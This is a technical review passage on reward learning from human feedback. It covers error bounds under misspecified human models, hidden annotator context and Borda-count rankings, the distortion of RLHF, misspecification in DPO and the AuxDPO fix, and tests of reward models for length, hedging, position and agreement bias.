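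The example depends on an unlucky observation as well as a person who behaves strangely. Hong and colleagues require each observed action to be the person's most likely one, but with continuous actions, the probability density can have a very high peak so narrow that the person rarely takes an action within it. They regard the construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice. It has no direct counterpart for comparisons, because the person has only two possible answers and unusual behavior cannot be confined to a tiny interval.

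The positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, so halving this bound on the error itself requires a quarter of the divergence. For small errors, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the choice probabilities, so halving the error in those probabilities is about enough.

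A short argument gives the same kind of bound for comparisons, and it covers distorted features as well. Let K be the average divergence between people's actual choices and the choices that the reward model predicts when it uses the true weights θ*. The limiting weights θ_μ minimise this average. Since it cannot fall below zero, moving from θ* to θ_μ lowers it by at most K. If the average loss has a curvature of at least c between these two points, moving a distance r away from the minimum raises it by at least cr²/2. Therefore

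‖θ_μ − θ*‖² ≤ 2K/c.

In the example where the learner misreads the sign in 10% of pairs, the true weight predicts that people choose the option 73% of the time, but they choose it 68% of the time, so K is about 0.0053. The curvature at a weight of 1 is 0.197, which gives an error bound of 0.23, close to the actual error of 0.22. The bound is looser when people's choices are very one-sided. At a lead of 3, the curvature of the logistic loss falls to 0.045, so the same K would allow an error of 0.48. If some feature never differs within the compared pairs, c is zero and there is no bound.

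Hong and colleagues' assumption of concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. They describe a small grid in which moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Seeing someone move up is then evidence for either of two very different rewards, and a slight error in the human model could change which one is inferred.

They found no such jumps in their experiments. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated either the risk of slipping in a wrong direction or the value of later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, and small divergences gave small errors. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played it, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy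 to imitate these players and used it as the true human model. As they moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards this policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

These results are encouraging, but in every experiment the program had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. With many reward parameters, there are more combinations of parameters that the data might barely constrain, so c could be much smaller. Hong and colleagues also bound the error in the reward, not the regret. They argue that no bound on regret is possible without knowing where the system will act, because in some environments even a slight difference in the reward leads to a large loss.

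## Annotators who differ in ways the reward model cannot see

Developers usually pool labels from many people and fit one reward model to all of them. Annotators differ in what they want and know, but the model receives only the prompt and responses, so these differences act as missing features. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. The term also covers batches of labels that follow different instructions, and lapses by a single person.

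Their opening example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For illustration, suppose mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 6 for the other 20%. The average value of mentioning it is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.4. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the answer that mentions the grant with probability 0.8σ(−1) + 0.2σ(6) ≈ 0.41, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is −0.34.

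The sign is wrong because the logistic curve flattens, as in the layout example. A low-income student with a lead of 6 picks the grant answer only slightly more often than someone with a lead of 3, so the labels leave out most of what the grant is worth to these students.

### Ranking by Borda count

The Borda count of an option is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random option from the same set (a comparison with itself counts as half a win). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda counts if people compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option any score.

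The proof uses the equation for the limiting weights, with one weight per option. For every option a, it requires

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c),

where r is the fitted score, p(a, c) is the share of choices that favour a over c, and both sums run over all options. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every option. The right side is the Borda count times the number of options. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

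The Borda winner can be a poor choice on average. This simplified version of an example from the same paper has two groups of people, who always pick the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | −1.24 |

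A system trained on these scores gives answer B and has a regret of 3, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. B scores highest because it wins every comparison with C, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C. If nobody had compared C with anything, A would have scored highest.

The 60% could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's Borda count to 0.43. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

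*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This seems to contradict the example. With one label per pair, an answer that wins all its comparisons also has the highest Borda count, so the two rules agree. But these are majorities in the dataset, and one label is a very small sample of what a population prefers.

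People can disagree without distorting the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every option. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because people disagree much more about the grant than about other content.

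Whether average utility is the right target is also debatable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A developer could reasonably choose B because it is acceptable to everyone, while A is worthless to 40% of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. My grant example would be less persuasive if the 20% were fanatics instead of poor students. Standard training, however, implicitly applies Borda count without anyone having considered the choice.

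### Why unlimited comparisons do not reveal the average

Suppose half of a population values option B 3 points more than option A, and the other half values B 1 point less than A. In a second population, half value B 1 point more than A, and half value it 3 points less. On average, B is better than A in the first population and worse in the second, but if people always pick the option they value more, the labels split evenly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of populations to prove that no method can always tell from such labels which option has the higher average value.

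When choices are noisy, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, but Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this is not enough to recover the average preference. In one of their populations, everyone values B at 0.69 more than A and therefore picks A a third of the time. In the other, half of the people value B at, for example, 6.91 more than A, and the other half value it at 0.69 less. A still wins a third of the comparisons, but B's average lead is 3.11. Any method therefore gives the same estimate of the lead for both populations, and for at least one of them that estimate is wrong by at least 1.2. Strengthening the first half's preference for B can make this error arbitrarily large.

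B is better on average in both of these populations, so a method could still get the order right. That isn't possible in the grant example, because a population in which everyone dislikes the grant by 0.34 would produce the same 41%.

These proofs assume two options and labels that don't identify the annotator. Procaccia and colleagues point out that earlier work showed a mixture of Bradley-Terry models can be identified when there are enough options, so recovery may still be possible in some richer datasets.

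### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda count depends on the other options in the set. Chatbots often write several nearly identical answers to a prompt, and each copy counts as another opponent. Procaccia and colleagues construct an example with three kinds of annotator, who now choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The last two columns give the zero-centred scores that a fit to unlimited labels would reach before and after someone adds an exact copy of C.

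| Answer | Value to 40% | Value to 30% | Value to 30% | Average value | Score without copy | Score with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.53 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| B | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| C | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.07 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

B wins 64% of its comparisons with C, while A wins only 45%. The copy makes these comparisons count twice, which puts B ahead of A although nobody's preferences have changed.

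To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two copies of an answer then split the weight that a single copy would get, and the scores in the example return to their original values. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy barely changes the weighted fit.

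Another experiment used a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions changed the standard fit's top-scoring topic from romance to art, but barely changed the weighted fit's scores. The paper cautions that ordinary answers to this prompt may not divide so neatly by topic, and it does not measure how common near-duplicates are in real datasets.

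The weighted fit still ranks answers by a kind of Borda count, with opponents spread evenly over the space of answers, so it still does not identify the average reward. The result also depends on how developers measure distance between answers. Two answers with similar embeddings can differ in the one fact that some annotators care about.

### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst population. If each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

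(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many people there are. If people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. For example, with β = 4.6, suppose about 30% of people value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and the others at 0.2. In any pair, each answer is then preferred half the time. The labels contain no information about which answer is special, so with many answers a method will almost never find it. The special answer has an average utility of 0.30 and the others 0.14, a ratio of about 2.2.

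The ratio approaches 2.34 as the minority shrinks and the value the majority places on the other answers falls from 0.2 toward zero, but the regret shrinks too. If the majority values the other answers at only 0.01, the two averages are 0.023 and 0.010, so distortion can be high even when the loss is negligible.

Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the bound above, so at most 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice the best achievable. With a KL limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

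The limit can make the policy choose a worse answer. Suppose 5% of people value answers A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0, and 95% value them at 0.22, 0 and 1. C appears in the data 99 times as often as A or B. Against C, B wins 5.9% of comparisons and A wins 5.0%, so the fit puts B above A. This wrong ranking would be harmless if the policy could give C, which has the highest score. But if the reference policy almost never gives C, the limit leaves a choice between A and B, and the policy chooses B, which has an average utility of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for A. The example depends on the compared answers being very different from the reference policy's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself. They also show that the distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently.

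An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward model. It searches for a policy that people prefer, on average, at least half the time to any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower bound exactly, whatever the KL limit. In the first table, it would choose A. It would still leave out the grant, because 59% of choices are against mentioning it.

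### Users who write their own prompts

So far, we have assumed that who labels a pair is unrelated to its topic. This assumption can fail when users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. A reward model fitted to their labels learns that people prefer technical answers to specialised questions. The labels provide little evidence about what a patient with the same question would prefer.

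Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the prompt and the preference. Recording expertise helps only if the data has overlap, meaning that each kind of user sometimes judges each kind of prompt and answer.

The case study by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The first part contains mostly ordinary requests, and the second contains prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers noticed that a reward model could infer the annotator's aim from the prompt. To hide the aim, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim.

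Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these extra labels to vary how often the aim matched the type of prompt, and gave the reward model the aim as an input. When the two always matched in training, all three of their models scored just below 55% on mismatched test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs. A model with a separate output for each aim did significantly better than one that received the aim alongside the text. Training the shared part of the network to discard information that predicts the aim helped further, especially when confounding was strong.

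Some of the failure may come from GPT-3.5's labels. These matched the original annotators' labels only 63% of the time when GPT-3.5 used the same aim, so a model that had learned the annotators' preferences perfectly could still have scored poorly on GPT-3.5's labels.

Weak overlap, as when one kind of pair is rare in the layout example, is more a problem of sample size than of persistent bias. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data from 0 to 0.9. Accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs from the same mix, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs in which the two were negatively correlated. When there is no overlap, as when only experts ever ask a question, more data of the same kind will not show what anyone else would prefer.

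### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and it predicts that people prefer a to b with probability

Φ((m(a) − m(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed score levels. A wide spread marks a response on which labels conflict for reasons the inputs do not explain. For a whole dataset, r² is the share of the variance in scores that the means account for.

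The first version had an r² of 0.53 on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, compared with 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone. The method thus detected the mixture of aims without a record of which aim produced each label.

They also tested 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. The two distributional models did somewhat worse when judged by their mean scores, at 31% and 32%. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution cut these rates to 20% and 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was then about 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The 20% result is only nine pairs fewer than the standard model's, so the 13% result is more convincing. These figures describe the reward models' preferences,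 and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

Scoring by a low percentile is sensible when the hidden disagreement is about harm. It would make matters worse in the grant example, where the wide spread comes from people who value the information highly, because the rule penalises any spread.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone do not determine the means and standard deviations. As usual, adding a constant to all the means changes no prediction. Doubling all the means and standard deviations together changes none either, so their common scale is also arbitrary. The choice of scale does not affect the order of responses to one prompt. But people usually compare responses only within a prompt, so the scale could differ between prompts, and a wider spread for one prompt might not mean more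 disagreement.

Their solution adds two labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, its mean quality is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2. The method improved reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. However, the threshold labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, and one judge's score contains little information about how much people differ.

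Even with good threshold labels, the model assumes a normal distribution, which fits poorly when annotators form two opposed groups. It also cannot distinguish annotators who disagree with each other from annotators who each answer at random.

### Recording who gave each label

If developers know which annotator gave each label, they can at least separate careless workers from careful ones. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a method that estimates one shared reward and a reliability β_s for each crowdworker s. The method assumes that worker s prefers option i to option j with probability σ(β_s(r_i − r_j)). As with the robot arm's demonstrations, it must fix the scale of the rewards for β_s to be meaningful.

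This method works if everyone wants the same thing. In the grant example, it would probably rate the low-income students as unreliable because their labels contradict the majority's, and then give those labels even less weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes the limits of describing a person by one number that stays fixed across contexts.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead uses a separate reward function for each type of person and aims to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. That could solve the problem for a chatbot that adapts to each user, but one that behaves the same way for everyone still needs some rule for combining the rewards.

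An annotator's name also does not show how closely they read a particular pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention varies between questions, the Bradley-Terry fit can reverse the true ranking, and that comparisons alone cannot separate reward from attention. It suggests recording response times along with the comparisons. To learn about annotators' aims, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices, or using their previous interactions as evidence.

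### Asking the same person again

When one person labels the same pair several times, we can see how consistently they choose and, under the Bradley-Terry model, infer how strongly they prefer one option. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many labels are enough to rank options by average utility.

If someone picks the first option with probability p, its lead for that person is logit(p). Single labels from many people reveal only the average of p, whereas the ranking requires the average of logit(p), which can be written as

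logit(p) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, where q = 1 − p.

Suppose the person picks the first option W times out of d. Let H_k stand for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. The average of H_W − H_(d−W) exactly equals the sum of the first d terms of the series, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. About log(1/Δ) labels per person are therefore enough to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious approach is to estimate each person's lead by maximum likelihood, cap the estimate at the largest possible lead, and average the results. This needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² labels, because the cap cuts off only overestimates and averaging over more people does not remove the resulting bias.

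The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on how consistently people choose. In the grant example, the expected estimate is −0.17 with one label per person and becomes positive only when each person gives 33 labels. It takes that many labels to distinguish the students' lead of 6 from a much smaller one.

Real datasets are far from this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from the chatbot leaderboard LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of the same question. They also give a randomised method that needs only a constant number of labels on average, although it occasionally has to ask someone for many more. All of these methods assume that a person's earlier answers don't influence their later ones, which becomes implausible well before the thirty-third repetition of a question.

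They also assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Labels determine only the product of β and a person's lead, so someone who cares twice as much is indistinguishable from someone who chooses twice as consistently. If low-income students were simply more careful annotators, an estimate from the same labels would overstate what the grant is worth to them, and repeating the comparisons would not reveal the error.

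## Direct preference optimization with a limited policy class

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to satisfy people's preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". The claim holds if the policy can set the probability of every response independently. A policy that can't do this has the same problem as a reward model with too few features.

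### The reward inside a policy

DPO starts from the solution to the penalised training problem, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is the implicit reward, which is positive for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference does. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy's weights to minimise it. For example, with β = 1, a policy that doubles the reference's probability for one response and halves it for another gives them implicit rewards of 0.69 and −0.69, which predicts that people prefer the first response 80% of the time.

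A language model computes all its probabilities from shared weights, so raising one probability also changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what this means for small changes from the starting weights θ₀:

implicit reward of y ≈ β(θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇ln π_ref(y).

The gradient ∇ln π_ref(y) lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of y. The reward model here is linear and uses the entries of this gradient as its features. Nobody picks these features, because the network's architecture and starting weights determine them.

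Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO projects the true reward onto the rewards that the policy can express. The projection uses KL divergence and weights each pair by how often people compared it.

### One weight and three responses

Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Initially θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0.

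| Pair | True difference | How often people pick the first | Implicit difference | θ that fits this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 27% | 2θ | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 73% | θ | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 88% | −θ | −2 |

No θ fits all three pairs. Response 2 is the best, so θ should be negative. But people also prefer response 1 to response 3, and the policy can only raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 by making θ positive, which lowers the probability of response 2. The labels comparing responses 1 and 3 therefore push the policy away from the best response, even though they are accurate.

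Suppose the data contains 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3. The equation for the limiting weight is then

5 × 2 × (0.27 − σ(2θ)) + 50 × (0.73 − σ(θ)) − 5 × (0.88 − σ(−θ)) = 0,

and its solution is θ = 0.40. With equal counts, the solution is −0.43.

| Policy | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
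| Start | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |

The unbalanced counts make the best response the least likely and leave the average reward below its starting value. Multiplying all the counts by a million would not change θ. If people compare the other two pairs equally often, the reversal begins when they compare responses 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. The starting policy gives each response a third of the time, so the problem is not coverage.

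The size of the harm depends on β, since the solution is θ = 0.40/β. At β = 10, the policy barely moves and the average reward is 0.99. At β = 0.1, the DPO policy gives response 1 in 98% of cases and its average reward is 0.98, although another policy in the same class could reach almost 2.

### Which pairs to compare

Equal counts can also lower the average reward. A starting policy with θ = 2 gives response 1 in 87% of cases, response 3 in 12% and response 2 in 2%. Equal counts again lower θ by 0.43, which cuts response 1 to 80%. Most of the lost probability goes to response 3, because response 2 is so rare to begin with, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

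Drawing both responses from the starting policy fixes this case. People then compare responses 1 and 3 about seven times as often as 1 and 2, so θ rises to 2.43 and the average reward to 0.93. The same mix of comparisons would be harmful with the uniform starting policy, so no fixed set of counts is right for every policy.

There is a general reason to draw pairs this way. When the reward differences are small, the limiting equation for such pairs has the same solution as maximising the true reward minus the KL penalty near the start, because σ(t) is about 1/2 + t/4 for small t. The solutions no longer match for larger differences, where the logistic curve flattens. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can fall short of the best available policy even with unlimited pairs from the reference policy.

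### Adding offsets that the policy cannot use

The repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response during training. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels by themselves and leave the policy where it was. Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only offsets that would make no difference if someone added them to the reward and trained the policy on it. For small steps and a single prompt, these satisfy

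Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇ln π_ref(y) = 0.

In the example with the uniform start, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset, d. The third offset can be zero because only differences matter. Matching the true rewards then requires θ + d = 1 and −θ + d = 2, which gives d = 1.5 and θ = −0.5. All three pairs now fit exactly, so the counts no longer matter. The average reward is 1.20.

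The guarantee applies when β is large and the policy stays close to the starting policy. With β = 1, the policy in this class that maximises the true reward minus the penalty has θ ≈ −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves θ in the right direction, but only half as far as it should.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. For each benchmark, the models trained either on part of it or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO ranked pairs more accurately than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although another variant, IPO, did better than both in one. The largest gaps between AuxDPO and DPO came after training on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, DPO lowered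 the smallest model's accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also had to generate answers to MMLU-Pro:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the model's accuracy fell below its starting level in several subjects, for example from 38% to 33% in history. This resembles the fall in average reward in the example, but training on general instruction data could make a model worse at history for other reasons. Better evidence for the theory comes from runs in which the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in those runs, as expected if the problem is too few adjustable directions. None of these experiments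 included two-stage training, in which developers first fit a reward model and then train the policy on it.

### Is two-stage training safer?

With a correct reward model, two-stage training could not have made the policy in the example worse. The starting policy is one of the candidates and has a KL penalty of zero, so the selected policy must have an average reward at least as high as the starting policy's.

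A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn the true rewards from any of the counts above. But if its only feature were 1 for response 1, −1 for response 2 and 0 for response 3, it would learn a weight of 0.40 from the unbalanced counts, and training on that reward would reproduce the DPO policy exactly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves more generally that, when training without a reference policy, the two methods give the same result if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

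Shi and colleagues work out the other cases, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class lacks the ideal policy, two-stage training is at least as good as DPO. If the policy class contains the ideal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO is at least as good as two-stage training. When both are limited in different ways, either method can do better.

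They checked this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, two-stage training with the true reward outperformed a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO did better.

The policy may be weaker than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To match the true reward exactly, the policy must estimate at each token how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy harder to fit than a reward model of the same size.

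However, ranking responses can be much easier than generating them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used DPO's loss to train a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the DPO-trained model could not generate a single correct cycle. The implicit reward measures only the change in a response's probability relative to the reference policy, so a correct route can score highly while remaining very unlikely.

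### What changes in a large network

The policy in the three-response example has one weight, while the Llama model has about 8 billion. That is roughly 12,000 weights for each response in UltraFeedback's 340,000 pairs. With so many weights, the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. If so, DPO could match any rewards on the training responses near the starting policy, and the conflict in the example would not arise for those responses.

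If the gradients were independent, only offsets of zero would satisfy AuxDPO's constraint, which would also undermine the explanation for its gains. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, "to avoid the trivial solution". AuxDPO's advantage when every weight is trainable may therefore come from some other effect of the offsets.

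Strictly speaking, a large network is still misspecified, since there are far more possible responses than weights. How much error this causes is unclear. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, expect the gap to be small for networks with more weights than they need. But Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, find that relatively few underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in a model's outputs across prompts and responses. This is evidence against treating the probabilities as independently adjustable, though it describes what trained models do, not everything that further training could make them do.

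Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and two-stage training diverge when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, but the KL penalty can make both methods keep favouring it. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse response ten times as often as the better one, the true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. DPO with a flexible enough policy and two-stage training with the true reward then both give the worse response 3.7 times as often as the better one.

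Even when a large network can fit the training pairs, the parametrisation affects how it scores new responses. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and separate reward models from the same six language models, with the same UltraFeedback data and loss. The implicit models were usually less accurate at ranking new responses, including paraphrases and translations, though they did as well or better on maths and code. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Training that raises the score of one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it. More varied comparisons might help, but no amount of data would help the policy with one weight.

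Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network also cannot remove the error that arises when no set of scores fits the preferences. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, any scores that reproduce both figures imply that they pick A over C 88% of the time. Labels pooled from annotators with different values can easily give a different figure, and then both DPO and a separate Bradley-Terry reward model will get at least one of the three probabilities wrong, however many weights they have.

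## Length and agreement with the user in language reward models

Nobody can write down the true reward for a chatbot's answers, so errors in a language reward model are harder to measure than in a simulated task. Researchers can instead change one property of an answer, such as its length, and see how the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this with five public reward models. One is an older model from 2023, built on the DeBERTa language model. The other four scored far higher on RewardBench 2. Three of those four, the Skywork models, share a training pipeline but start from different language models.

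### Tests of length, hedging, position and agreement

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one, both averaging roughly 180 words. A language model then rewrote the correct answer at about 480 words. A good reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one at either length. To test the effect of expressed uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model scored it above a wrong one. To test for position bias, they listed four options in the question and moved the correct one through all four places.

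To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues had the user's message suggest a wrong answer. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, so any agreement with the user's mistake is hard to attribute to an inability to identify the correct answer.

| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, short | Same, long | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Spread across positions, maths (points) | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
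|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 | 28 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 | 17 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 | 8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 | 11 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 | 8 | 31% |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over the four positions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 5 points or less for the four newer models.

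DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It does no better than chance on the short ones, so it seems to use length in place of correctness. The newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. A 480-word solution to a school maths problem is arguably worse than a short one, but it should not lose to a wrong answer. (If the rewriting introduced mistakes, some of the penalty is deserved.)

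The bias against length does not hold everywhere. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt. A single figure for "length bias" can therefore be misleading.

The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model was right. On maths questions that the four newer models ranked wrongly, they still scored the direct answer above the hedged one more than 99% of the time.

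### What a linear correction removes

The correction acts on the final-layer activations h, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score. Fein and colleagues average the activations for long answers and for short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that tracks length. They then replace h with

h − (pᵀh)p.

If the score is a linear function vᵀh, projecting the length direction p out of h lowers the score by (vᵀp)(pᵀh). Since vᵀp is the reward model's weight on the length direction, the correction sets this weight to zero without changing the others. It needs no retraining and few labelled examples.

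Removing the cue works well for length and hedging. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71% to 81%. But DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell from 84% to 47%, because the model had no other cue to rely on. The accuracy lost to hedging fell to under 2 points for every model. Results for position were mixed. DeBERTa's spread on maths fell from 28 points to 4, but Skywork-Llama-8B's did not change.

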